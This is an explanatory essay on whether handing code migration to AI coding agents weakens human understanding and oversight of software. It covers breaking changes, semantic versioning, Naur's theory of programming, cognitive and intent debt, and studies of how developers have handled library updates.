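# Does handing code migration to AI agents erode human understanding of software?

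## Code migration and the argument about lost understanding

Code migration means changing a program so that it keeps working when something it depends on changes, such as a library, a framework or the programming language itself. Nearly every program that stays in use for long needs some migration, because it depends on code that other people keep changing. Programmers used to do this work by hand or with simple scripts. AI systems now do much of it, and some engineers and researchers fear that the people responsible for a program will stop understanding it.

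### Dependencies, versions and breaking changes

A dependency is outside code, usually a library, that a program needs to run. A travel site might use one library to talk to its database and another to fetch fares from airlines. Libraries have dependencies too, so a program ends up relying on code its programmers never chose. Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2021), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, describe such a chain in npm, JavaScript's main package manager (a tool that installs and updates dependencies). In this chain, ember-cli uses express, which uses body-parser, which uses bytes. A careless change to bytes can break ember-cli, even if ember-cli's developers have never heard of bytes.

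Libraries change through numbered releases, and the number indicates how risky an upgrade is. Under the common convention, set out in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a version such as 3.1.0 has a major number (3), a minor number (1) and a patch number (0). Maintainers raise the patch number for a bug fix, the minor number for a new feature that leaves old uses working, and the major number for any incompatible change. If a library named Firetruck needs a feature that first appeared in version 3.1.0 of another library, Ladder, Firetruck's maintainers can accept every Ladder version from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. The package manager then installs new Ladder versions in that range as they come out, without anyone changing Firetruck's code.

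Nobody enforces semantic versioning. Karafka's *Upgrades Versions Lifecycle and EOL*, the policy for a family of Ruby libraries, openly departs from it but still limits patch releases to bug fixes and minor, "risk-free" improvements. Maintainers who follow the convention can still misjudge which changes are incompatible, and the SemVer specification advises developers to verify that an upgrade works.

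A breaking change is a change to a library or interface that makes code relying on it fail or behave differently. An interface, or API, is the set of functions and settings that a library offers to other programs. *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications* (Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues, 2024) separates syntactic changes from behavioural ones. A syntactic change alters the form of the interface, such as by removing a function or changing the type of value it takes. In a language like Java, the compiler, which checks source code as it translates it for the machine, will usually reject the old call. A behavioural change alters what the code does but not the form of the interface, so the program still compiles and starts but goes wrong afterwards.

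*Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chat-bot plugin that runs polls about coffee shops. The plugin called a function in lodash, a JavaScript library, to draw three random items from a list. The call returned three items in lodash 3.10.1. In 4.17.21 it still runs, because JavaScript does not check the number of arguments, but it returns only one. The plugin then stores an empty list of venues and fails six of its tests. The change in major version from 3 to 4 indicated that something had changed, but not what. A literature review, *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), finds that behavioural changes make up 68.1% of the breaks in npm and are hard for current tools to detect.

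Developers mostly learn of such breaks from a test suite, a set of automatic checks that compare a program's actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. If a test that used to pass now fails, that suggests a regression, meaning a change has broken something that worked. Jayasuriya and colleagues applied 30,548 dependency updates to Java projects and reran the projects' own tests. Behavioural changes made tests fail in 2.30% of the updates, and two thirds of those changes had arrived in minor or patch releases, which are supposed to be safe. The true rate is probably higher, since tests can only catch faults in the code they run. Of the projects they considered, 43.25% had no test suite.

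Changes to a shared program normally go through a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before anyone merges it. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a process in which reviewers comment line by line while automated checks, including the test suite, run on the proposed code. A pull request can now come from a coding agent, an AI model that reads, edits, runs and tests code over many steps with little human input. Unlike a chatbot that suggests code for a programmer to paste in, an agent can change forty files, run the tests, read the failures and try again before anyone looks at the result.

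### Four sizes of migration

Migrations differ enormously in size, and what a person could learn from one differs too.

The smallest migration is a version bump, which raises the version number of a dependency and changes nothing else. Software automated much of this before agents existed. Dependabot, a GitHub tool, opens the pull request automatically. According to GitHub's *About Dependabot version updates*, the developer then has to check that the tests pass, read the release notes, and merge the pull request. The developer can do all of this without opening the program's own code.

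Replacing a changed interface takes more work, because all the code that uses the old interface has to change too. *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration* (2025) tested an agent on ten applications that needed a newer version of SQLAlchemy, a Python database library, and counted how many calls it converted correctly. Switching to a competing library is similar work, and *SPELL* (2026) describes it as largely manual and error-prone.

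Moving to a new framework or language version requires deeper changes to the program. A framework is a library that determines a program's overall structure, so replacing one means rearranging code as well as renaming calls. Even in the modest case of moving Python tests from the older framework unittest to Pytest, many projects took a long time or never finished, according to a study by Barbosa and Hora summarised in *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (2026).

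The largest kind of migration is porting a whole program to another language, as engineers did in 2026 when they moved Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from Zig to Rust. A faithful port keeps the original's structure, file by file and function by function, while other ports redesign the program. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, redesign 12 features of a shopping-mall management system. It moved them from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008, to a new layered design in C#. As a baseline, Alves, who maintains the old system, first catalogued 331 business rules and database operations in its code by hand. The agent then got one standard prompt per feature and no human correction. On average, the new version matched 70% of the old behaviour, with 92% for simple features and 47% for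 complex ones. Anthropic has since superseded the Claude model used in the study.

The boundaries are loose. The coffee-shop plugin's developers would have begun with a version bump and ended up rewriting code.

### A timeout that changes units

Suppose the travel site fetches fares with a library function that takes an address and a timeout, the longest time to wait for an answer:

```
fares = fetch(airline_url, 30)
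```

In version 3.1.0 of the library, a timeout of 30 means thirty seconds. Version 3.1.1 switches to milliseconds. The argument is a whole number in both versions, so the code still compiles, but the program now gives up after thirty milliseconds. If an airline's server takes two seconds to answer, the airline appears to be down on the site.

Something close to this happened in September 2025. WaterDrop, Karafka's library for sending messages between programs, gained a feature called a connection pool on 23 September. Four days later, according to Karafka's *WaterDrop changelog*, patch release 2.8.11 changed the pool's timeout from seconds to milliseconds, labelled "Fix". The default wait stayed the same, going from 5 to 5000, so the change could hurt only users who had set their own timeout in those four days.

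Library authors can make the same change in a way that developers will notice. Grin (2025), in *Renamed daemon timeout option and info type*, switched a web-server library's timeout from seconds to milliseconds and renamed the option, so that old code no longer compiles. AWS's *Timeout parameter changes* describes a switch from plain numbers to Duration objects, which include the unit. Both approaches turn a behavioural break into a syntactic one, so developers discover it when they upgrade.

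In the quiet version, the repair is a tiny edit. When WaterDrop moved several other settings to milliseconds in 2024, Karafka's *Upgrading to WaterDrop 2.7* instructed users to replace 30 with 30_000, which is one way to write 30,000 in Ruby. Making that edit safely in the travel site takes much more work.

The developer first has to connect missing fares with a library upgrade, although the error log records only unreachable airlines, and then find every place that sets the number. The 30 may be in the call, a settings file, or a helper function that other parts of the site also use. If a second library reads the same setting and still expects seconds, multiplying it by a thousand fixes the fares but turns a thirty-second wait elsewhere into one of more than eight hours. This kind of tracing is hard for agents too. *Update from Hell* (2026), a test of coding agents on dependency upgrades,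 includes a case in which the agent had to follow a changed type through interfaces, wrappers and helper functions. Both of the repairs it examines in detail missed part of that path.

What the site does after a timeout matters as much as where the timeout value is stored. Grin warns that timeouts below 1,500 milliseconds may cut off valid connections and add load as clients automatically retry. This is a nuisance for a fare search, but retrying a booking can buy a second seat if the airline accepted the first request just after the site stopped waiting. Karafka reports that WaterDrop's users often made a similar mistake, taking a timeout error to mean that a message had not been sent when only the wait for confirmation had ended.

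The developer may also learn why somebody picked thirty, from a comment in the code or a colleague who remembers. Perhaps one airline is slow at night. If the test suite replaces the airlines with a stand-in that answers instantly, every test will pass at thirty milliseconds, and the developer will learn that the tests never covered waiting. None of this knowledge appears in the pull request, which adds four characters.

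A developer in a hurry could skip nearly all of it: find the call, add the zeros, run the tests, merge.

### The argument

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two such cases, an agent that acts faster than a person can review and an agent that works outside the reviewer's expertise.

For code, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect quantity to be the first obstacle to human understanding. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code, and they argue that approving AI-written output without comprehending it is meaningless. Some working programmers have similar fears. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*,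 reviewed 76 sources, mostly practitioners' articles, on cognitive debt, the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. Some of the writers miss what one of them calls "understand-while-coding". Another points out that "supervising Claude requires the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse". Because the review selected sources that discuss the problem, it can describe these fears but not show how many programmers share them. Tavantzis and colleagues also note that the gap is older than AI, since developers have always reused libraries and pasted in code that they did not fully understand.

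Both works are about AI-written code in general. Applied to migration, the fear becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Migration work gives developers understanding of their software that they would otherwise lack.
2. Agents are taking that work over.
3. Directing and reviewing agents does not replace that understanding.
4. People need that understanding to oversee the software.

Therefore, delegating migration to agents weakens human oversight of software.

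The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for the same migration work. If premise 1 holds only for whole-program ports and premise 2 only for version bumps, the conclusion does not follow. If a premise fails, oversight might still be weakening for some other reason, but this argument would not show it.

Premise 1 is false if migrating by hand teaches people little about their own program, either because most developers fix timeouts the hurried way or because most learn about the library but not the program. It is also false if they would learn the same things anyway by building features and tracking down bugs.

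"Taking over" in premise 2 implies that people would otherwise have done the work. Many migrations stall or never begin, and if agents mostly do those, developers don't miss anything they would have learned. The premise also fails if agents write the code but people still investigate where the number comes from, why it is thirty, and what a retry does.

An experiment could settle premise 3, at least for one program. Some developers would migrate the program by hand, while others would direct an agent and review its work. Everyone would then explain the program and repair an unfamiliar fault without the agent. If the two groups did about equally well, the premise would be false.

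The remaining question is whether human understanding is needed at all. Premise 4 fails if test suites, other AI models or mathematical proofs of correctness can catch faults as reliably without anyone who knows the code. It could also fail more narrowly, if overseers need to know what the software should do and which failures are serious, but not how it works. The timeout example makes this distinction difficult to apply. Airlines get thirty seconds because one of them is slow at night. That is a fact about the business, but the only trace of it may be a number in the code.

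## What it means to understand a codebase

The fear about migration is that people will stop understanding their codebase, all the source code that makes up a program. Understanding can mean several things, including knowing what the code does and knowing why it was written that way. For example, a travel site might give airlines thirty seconds to respond because one airline was slow. One developer might read every line of the code and still not know the reason for the limit, while a colleague remembers the slow airline but couldn't find the limit in the code.

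### Naur's theory of programming

Much of the current debate goes back to a 1984 lecture by Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that programmers mainly produce knowledge of how a program handles some activity in the world. Naur called this knowledge a theory and regarded the program text and its documentation as secondary.

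Naur takes the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur's example is Newton's mechanics. Someone who knows that force equals mass times acceleration but can't see how the law applies to a pendulum doesn't have the theory.

According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can match each part of its text to something in the world, and the other way round. The programmer can also justify each part, and can fit in a new demand by seeing how it resembles what the program already does. For example, a developer with the theory of the travel site knows that the timeout is 30 seconds because of one slow airline, and why ten seconds would be too few. If the company starts selling train tickets, that developer can judge whether a slow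 railway server is the same problem or a different one.

Naur drew mainly on two cases. In one, a team he calls group A had written a compiler for a certain language and computer. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer and decided to build on group A's. Group B had the annotated source code, extensive design notes and group A's advice. Even so, it proposed several major additions as patches that would have wrecked the compiler's simple structure. That structure already had facilities for such additions, and the documentation covered them at length. Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that haphazard additions had made it useless.

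The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied on memory and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers who ran particular installations had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's programmers solved easily.

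The mistakes Naur reports in the compiler case came from extending the language. The program was also moving to a new computer, as in a migration, but he mentions no trouble with the move. The case is therefore better evidence that people need a theory to extend a program than that they need one to port it.

Naur also held that nobody could write down a program's theory, even in principle, because it depends on recognising similarities that no set of rules can capture. Two cases can't establish that. Group B failed to learn the design from the documents it had, but better documents might have worked. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) offers the opposing view that well-written prose conveys a program's theory very effectively. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) relies on the code itself, on the grounds that coding agents remember nothing between sessions and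 that people can inspect, run and check code but not an idea in a programmer's head.

The argument about migration depends only on programmers leaving important knowledge unwritten much of the time, not on Naur's strong claim. There is evidence of this from long before coding agents. In *Maintaining mental models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) found through surveys and interviews that developers put great effort into recovering such knowledge from the code and from teammates, then kept it only in memory.

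### Four kinds of understanding

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a program behaves and why it has the design it has. Naur's "theory" is a demanding version of the same idea. A migration may add to one part of that picture and leave the rest blank, so it helps to separate four things a developer might know. For the travel site, they answer questions like these:

- **What a piece of code does.** What happens when an airline doesn't answer within the timeout?
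- **Which rules hold across the whole program.** Does every part of the site measure timeouts in the same unit? May any part of it retry a booking automatically?
- **Why the programmers built it that way.** Why thirty?
- **How to change it safely.** If thirty becomes ten, which fares disappear, and would any test notice?

A patient reader can usually work out what a piece of code does from the text. The rules it must follow are harder to work out, because often no single file contains them, and code that breaks a rule can look sensible on its own. The reasons behind the code may not be in the text at all. *Software Development at Microsoft Observed* (Venolia, DeLine and LaToza, 2005) reports a survey that gave Microsoft developers a list of possible problems. The most common was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code, which 66% agreed was a problem for them, and 61% had trouble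 keeping track of changes elsewhere that affected their own code. Changing a program safely draws on all of this knowledge, and also on knowing what the tests leave out.

How much a migration by hand exercises this understanding depends on the kind of migration. A version bump that goes well exercises almost none of it. Replacing a changed interface makes the developer read the code around each call, but the developer learns a program-wide rule only if something like a shared timeout setting complicates the change. Developers should learn more about such rules from a framework change, because the framework determines the order in which things happen and where errors go, and they have to rearrange code without breaking either.

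A developer who ports a whole program by hand has to read nearly all of it, and so learns thoroughly what the code does. But the question of why the code does it comes up only occasionally, usually when the original does something odd and the developer has to decide whether it is a bug or a requirement. In a faithful port, the developer can copy the odd behavior without finding out the reason for it.

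All of these migrations aim to preserve the program's behaviour, so they give little practice in Naur's third ability, changing a program to meet a new demand from the world. On this reasoning, migration teaches people a lot about what code does, something about rules, and much less about reasons. People can also read the old code without rewriting it themselves, as Alves did by cataloguing the shopping-mall system's rules before an agent rewrote the system.

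### Storey's three debts

Programmers often describe neglected work on a program as debt. The metaphor dates from 1992, when Ward Cunningham used it to describe shipping immature code, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Shipping such code saves the team time now but risks slow, difficult development later.

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, extends the metaphor in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which separates three kinds of debt by where they are. Technical debt is in the code and consists of shortcuts and poor design that make it hard to change. Cognitive debt is in people and builds up when a team's shared understanding wears away faster than the team renews it. Intent debt is in documents, specifications and tests, and consists of goals, constraints and reasons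 that nobody recorded there or kept up to date.

On the travel site, a timeout set in five different places would be technical debt. If nobody remembered the slow airline, that would be cognitive debt. The missing comment beside the timeout would be intent debt.

Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course where teams used AI to build products quickly. By the eighth week, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together. The example is a good illustration but weak evidence. The code may well have been messy too, and the team had also failed to write down its reasons, so an outsider can't tell how much of the trouble each debt caused.

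Storey expects the debts to make one another worse. Without recorded reasons, newcomers can't form an accurate mental model. People with poor mental models make poor changes, which make the code harder to understand.

The debts can also occur separately. Storey (2026), in *The Missing Stop Sign*, compares a young company to the Irish countryside where she grew up. Local drivers know who has right of way at the unmarked crossroads, and nothing goes wrong until a stranger turns up. A small team that talks all day may understand its program very well but have written almost nothing down, so its cognitive debt is low and its intent debt is high. New colleagues used to arrive rarely, but a coding agent, Storey points out, is a stranger at the start of every session.

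### What cognitive debt is not

Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of a team or project. Developers have never needed to understand a whole large system individually, and a team is in good shape if its members know enough between them to change the program safely. Tavantzis and colleagues similarly see no problem if a developer doesn't know something, as long as a colleague does and the developer can access that knowledge. So a team can lose understanding just by losing track of who knows what, even if no one forgets how the code works. If developers who directed an agent explain a program badly when tested alone, the experiment shows that each of them has a gap in understanding, but others on their team might still have the missing knowledge.

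Losing general programming skill is a different problem from losing understanding of a codebase, although both are sometimes called "cognitive debt." *The Comprehension Gap* traces one use of the term to a study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, where it described a decline in individuals' mental engagement and skills. An excellent programmer who has just joined the travel site doesn't understand it yet, and the only person who knows about the slow airline may be a mediocre programmer who has looked after the site for ten years.

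Data on developers' skill can easily be mistaken for data on their understanding of a codebase. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026) combines an interview with Storey and a survey of former interns at Infobip, a software company. Interns from before the spread of AI tools rated their technical growth at 2.50 points on average, and later interns at 1.56. The earlier interns have also had more years to improve, which may explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, the ratings concern skill and don't measure whether anyone at Infobip understands its software less well.

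Cognitive debt is also distinct from messy code. Storey told LeadDev that a team can have clean, well-tested code and still be unable to explain it. Conversely, some people who wrote a messy program years ago still know exactly which parts cause problems. Tools can scan files for duplicated code or tangled dependencies, but these scans can't show what the team has forgotten.

### Comprehension debt, and how much a team needs to know

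Many writers use the term "comprehension debt" for similar ideas, but they define it differently. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human genuinely understands. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits the term to Jason Gorman and compares what a team knows with what it needs to know to maintain and modify the code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026) uses the term only for understanding that a team knowingly puts off because the code works.

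The important difference is that Ahmad's definition mentions a need to understand the code, while Osmani's doesn't. Suppose an agent writes a 10,000-line script to convert the travel site's old bookings, and the team runs it once, checks the results and deletes it. By Osmani's definition, the debt rose by thousands of lines while the script existed. By Ahmad's, it hardly rose, because nobody was ever going to maintain the script. But if the agent also writes the 200 lines that determine whether to retry a payment, and nobody understands them, the team has a serious debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) concludes from Ahmad's definition that the amount of AI use is a poor guide to the debt, since a heavy user can keep it low and one obscure but critical component can make it high.

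This is why cognitive debt is defined relative to the understanding that the work requires. Not knowing something is a debt only if someone will need to know it. The definition also covers code that no human ever understood, because a team can still know less than it needs to even when there was no understanding to erode.

A gap like this may stay hidden until someone needs the missing knowledge. Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 software engineering students in Sweden, some of whom had accepted AI-written code without understanding it. One reported struggling with even the simplest syntax when they had to change the code. The diaries are students' own accounts, so they show how the problem can arise but not how common it is among professionals.

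The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what a team will need. It is fairer to set the requirement before an outage, because if it is set afterwards, every outage seems to prove that the team had a debt. The travel site's team might agree, for instance, that two people should always be able to say whether a retry can buy a second seat, and to switch retries off within ten minutes.

Some of the understanding a team lacks may be easy to get when it's needed. In *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, Phoenix (2026) replies to Osmani that teams should make understanding easy to regenerate instead of trying to understand more, because a loan that costs nothing to refinance is hardly a debt. This is reasonable for what a piece of code does, which an agent can explain on request, but it works less well for why the code was written that way. If nobody recorded the slow airline, an agent can read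 the number 30 but can only guess the reason for it. Some problems are also too urgent to wait for an explanation, such as when the site is selling people second seats.

### Three hard cases

Hardly anyone on a web team has read all the libraries their program uses, and they usually don't need to. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, calls abstraction a licence to forget, because a good interface lets people ignore what lies beneath it. The travel site's developers needed to know the timeout's unit, which is part of how the library's interface behaves, but not how the library counts. An unread library is therefore not a debt in itself, but it can become one if it stops behaving as its interface specifies, or if its maintainers abandon it and the team has to repair it. Unread agent-written code in the team's own program is like an abandoned library from the start, because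 no outside maintainers understand it.

In Naur's terms, a program is dead once all its authors have left. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. There would be no debt if no one ever asked for such a change, but even a program that does everything its users want will probably need a migration eventually.

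Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documentation alone. He then described the attempt as costly, frustrating and likely to produce a theory that differs from the authors' and doesn't quite fit the program text. Together, these claims seem to mean that a new team can come to understand a dead program, but not as its authors did. Naur advised throwing the old text away and solving the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more, though he gave no figures.

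The definitions differ most on a system that only one person understands. Storey lists this among the signs of cognitive debt. Ahmad treats it separately, because unevenly spread knowledge may still be enough. Whether it is enough depends on the work the team plans to do. If the expert is available and only has to answer questions, the team understands enough for now but risks losing that knowledge if the expert leaves. If colleagues have to review the expert's pull requests, the team already understands too little, because none of them can judge the changes.

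The expert may also know less than others assume. In one of Storey's student teams, according to LeadDev, a single member had supervised the AI that wrote the code and seemed to be the one who understood it. When the code needed a change, this student admitted they couldn't make it, because every attempt broke something else.

### Was understanding always partial?

One objection is that agents can't have taken away a full understanding of software, because programmers never had one. Haldar points out that nobody writing an app also thinks about the operating system and the processor. In 2005, most developers in the Microsoft survey struggled to understand the reasons behind code. In a post on the reactions to her idea, Storey (2026) reports a related complaint from Michael Würsch and others, who see cognitive debt as a failure of ordinary discipline that clear specifications, thorough reviews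 and good documentation should prevent.

Storey accepts most of this but replies that the gap can now grow much faster and is harder to notice. People who write code themselves, even badly, have to form some idea of how it works, but they can accept an agent's code without forming one. Disciplined teams face the same pressure, because structure has become easy to produce while understanding is still hard to build.

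The rate of change matters even if understanding was always partial. Suppose a team can properly take in 2,000 changed lines a week. If its members write 1,500, they keep up, even though they may never have understood the older parts of the program. If agents produce 10,000, the team falls behind by 8,000 lines every week. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes something like this happening to him. He had agents add whole features to some of his projects and didn't review the code. It worked surprisingly well, but he lost any firm mental model of what the projects could do, and each further feature became harder to reason about.

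One programmer's experience and a plausible mechanism don't establish how often programmers lose understanding of their code. Storey (2026) listed how to measure cognitive debt among the open questions in the post that introduced her idea.

Counting lines would also exaggerate how much understanding a migration loses. Willison's agents were adding behaviour he had never known, while a migration is meant to keep behaviour the same. After an agent ports the travel site to another language, a developer who knew about the slow airline still knows about it. The knowledge that goes out of date is mostly about where things are and how the language handles them, and a faithful port preserves some of that too. If the developers who wrote the site left years ago, the current team has little understanding to lose, but it would gain some by doing the port itself.

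## What developers did about breaking changes before agents

The argument's first premise is that migration gives developers understanding they would otherwise lack. This can be true only of migrations that people carried out, and only if the work involved their own code. Research from before coding agents covers both conditions fairly well, mostly for open-source Java or JavaScript projects.

### Leaving the old version in place

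Developers often ignored new releases. In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, Kula, German and colleagues reconstructed the update history of 4,659 Java projects on GitHub that were still active in 2015. These projects contained 48,495 separate systems. The median system had 147 dependencies but only one recorded round of updates, and the median round covered two libraries.

The study's best-known figure, 81.5%, is an average across library versions, although the abstract gives it as the share of systems that kept outdated dependencies. For each of 2,736 versions that already had a successor, Kula and colleagues calculated the number of systems using it at the end of the period as a percentage of the highest number that had ever used it. If five systems used a version at its peak and two still used it at the end, the result for that version was 40%. Some versions may have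 peaked only recently, which would have given their users little time to leave, but that can't be the whole explanation. JUnit 3.8.1, a testing library released in 2002, still had 342 users, as many as ever, although a much newer series was available. Moving to that series also meant moving to a newer version of Java.

Things looked similar six years later. Jayasuriya, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *An extended study of syntactic breaking changes in the wild*, copied thousands of Java repositories in June 2021 and examined 18,415 artifacts, the separately built parts of projects that use the build tool Maven. These had 142,355 direct dependencies, of which 71.6% were out of date. That share may be too low, because the total includes almost 20,000 dependencies whose files sit inside the project itself, and Maven doesn't suggest updates for those. Without them, the share is 83%. About half of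 all the dependencies were behind by only a minor or patch release, which should be safe to install under semantic versioning.

A snapshot like this can't show whether a team updates twice a year or never. Kula and colleagues' histories suggest that many systems were hardly ever updated. To find out why, the researchers wrote to projects that still used a library version with a published security flaw, and 16 replied. Eleven of the 16 hadn't known about the flaw, and eleven updated after hearing from the researchers. Respondents also mentioned customers who wanted new features first, a library that only the tests used, and a lack of people with "spare time" to check that the new version worked. Sixteen replies are too few to show how common each reason is, but the respondents saw updating as a chore. In projects that never updated, there was no manual migration for anyone to learn from.

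### What an update breaks

When somebody does update a library, the program usually still builds. Jayasuriya, Ou and colleagues wrote a script that raised one dependency at a time to its latest stable version and recompiled the project. Of the 70,840 updates the script could apply, 79% built successfully and 11.58% produced compilation errors, which indicate a syntactic break. The remaining 9% or so failed for other reasons, mostly files that Maven couldn't find and faulty build settings, judging by a sample of 30 error logs.

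Waiting makes a break more likely when a team finally updates. When the script moved through the releases one by one, only 4.35% of the steps broke the program. A team that jumps straight to the latest version has to deal with the changes from all the skipped releases at once. The team might learn more from one large update than from a series of small ones, or it might put off the work for another year because there is so much to do.

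Many syntactic breaks have routine repairs. About a fifth of those in the study came from indirect dependencies. A program may call functions from a library it never declared, because a library it did declare uses that one. If the declared library later stops using that library or switches to a different version of it, those calls stop working. In the online developer discussions that Jayasuriya and colleagues examined, the most common advice was to exclude the indirect library in the project's settings. Other frequent suggestions were to declare it or to update the library that brought it in. All three are edits to a configuration file. A developer who makes one learns that the program relied on an undeclared library, but doesn't need to learn much about the program itself.

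Other breaking changes only move or rename code. For *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs* (2018), Brito, Xavier and colleagues monitored 400 popular Java libraries for 116 days in 2017 and emailed the programmers soon after each possible breaking change. The programmers confirmed 59 breaking changes. Of these, 47% were refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, mainly by moving or renaming parts of it. One programmer had moved some classes to prepare for a feature that retrieved chart data, so anyone using those classes had to update their own code with the new location. Only three changes fixed bugs. Most were made to support new features, simplify the interface or make the code easier to maintain.

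The library programmers thought most of their changes would need only minor work from users. They may have underestimated the work, since they wouldn't be doing it themselves, but they were surely right about simple renamings. The compiler lists every line that uses the old name, and the developer types in the new one and learns it in the process.

Behavioural breaks require more thought because the compiler doesn't report them. Jayasuriya and colleagues' study of behavioural changes includes a small example from jsoup, a library for reading and writing web pages. Up to version 1.7.3, jsoup wrote an image tag as `<img />`. From version 1.8.1, it writes `<img>` when the output is HTML. Browsers accept both, but a program that searches the text for the old form no longer finds it.

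In another project in the same study, a test sent a request to a web service and expected the code 200 (success). After an update to guice-servlet, a library for handling web requests, the service returned 404 (not found). The test report lists both codes and the line of the test that compared them, but not guice-servlet. To repair the fault properly, the developer has to follow the request through the program and find where the new version sends it somewhere else.

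The researchers reran each failing test suite ten times to exclude tests that fail at random, then checked the intermediate releases to find the first one that caused the failure. Major updates broke behaviour most often, in 3.52% of cases, against 2.26% for minor updates and 1.60% for patches. Of the failures, 59% were errors that stopped the test, such as a missing value where the program needed one. These errors give the developer a place to start looking, although nearly a fifth of them began in another library connected to the program or to the updated library. In the other 41%, the program usually ran to the end and gave the wrong answer.

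Even when an update broke behaviour, some of the repairs would teach little about the program, because in 43% of these updates the project used the changed library only for its tests.

These rates give a rough idea of how often developers have to look at the code after an update. If a team updated 100 outdated Java dependencies, about 12 of the updates would fail to compile, 9 would fail to build for other reasons and 79 would build. Of those 79, about two would fail a test because behaviour had changed. The two studies started from the same pool of repositories but kept different parts of it, so the combined figures are only approximate. They also leave out behavioural breaks that no test caught. Those might teach a developer the most, but only after causing problems for users.

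### Recovering by changing a number

In JavaScript, a migration can start without anyone deciding to do one, because the package manager npm installs new minor and patch releases automatically. To study the resulting breaks, Venturini and colleagues picked 384 npm packages at random, rebuilt 3,230 of their past releases with the library versions available at the time, and ran the tests. A dependency had broken 11.7% of the packages at least once.

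The researchers found 64 separate cases. Minor and patch releases each caused 44% of them. The study covered only updates that semantic versioning treats as compatible, so it doesn't show whether major releases are safer. In 58% of cases, the fault was in a library that the affected package had received only through another dependency.

In half of the 64 cases, the developers of the faulty library fixed it, after a median of seven days. The affected package's own developers fixed the problem in 13 cases, after a median of 134 days, and the developers of a package between it and the faulty library did so in 12. In the other seven cases, nobody had fixed anything. The study's abstract says that clients recovered on their own in half of the cases, but the results give 39.1%, and that includes fixes made in the packages in between.

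When developers did repair the break themselves, they mostly edited a version number. In 23 cases, before the faulty library had a fix, developers of the affected package or of one in between changed the version they used. In 12 of these, they moved to a newer release that already existed. The package fakeredis, for instance, stopped working when the redis library renamed a function. Its developers went back to the previous release of redis, so they didn't yet have to adapt to the new name.

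A small edit can follow a long investigation, as with the travel site's timeout. Somebody had to work out which library was at fault, and it could be up to four levels down the chain of dependencies. Some developers also had to rewrite part of their own code. The maintainers of Karma, a tool that runs tests in web browsers, did this after the library socket.io replaced a list of connections with a lookup table. Venturini and colleagues counted which developers recovered and which version they chose, but not how much code those developers read first. Still, a developer can trace a fault to a library and go back to an earlier release without learning how their own program uses the function that changed.

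### Who pays for a change

How much migration a developer has to do also depends on the customs of the programming community. For *When and How to Make Breaking Changes* (2021), Bogart, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 28 developers, mostly around 2015, from three communities with very different customs.

In Eclipse, a programming environment built from plugins, the maintainers of the core code carry most of the burden of keeping plugins working. Their "prime directive" is not to break existing users' code. They keep old functions alongside new ones, and one function they marked as obsolete in 2004 was still there in 2020. As a result, a plugin's author may have almost nothing to migrate. One plugin author told the researchers that he tested his plugin against each yearly release and, if it worked, didn't care much about the rest.

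CRAN, the main package repository for the statistical language R, spreads the work of a breaking change among more people. The newest version of every package has to work with the newest version of every other. Before making a breaking change, a maintainer has to warn the owners of affected packages and should give them at least two weeks to adapt. If the owners don't adapt, CRAN may move their packages to its archive of old software, where they are harder to install. Of the three communities, this one comes closest to making people migrate by hand. Some of its developers responded by relying on fewer libraries, and a few copied or rewrote the functions they needed. Developers probably learn more from rewriting a function than from updating it, but few would rewrite a large library.

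npm leaves most of the cost with the users of a library and lets them decide when to pay it. Maintainers can break things freely as long as they raise the major version number, and two versions of a library can run side by side in one program. One maintainer's advice to anyone unhappy with a change was to fix the dependency at the exact old version, which puts off the problem "until the day that you need some new thing". Another npm developer explained why his team didn't upgrade more often: "It's more work than you'd hope."

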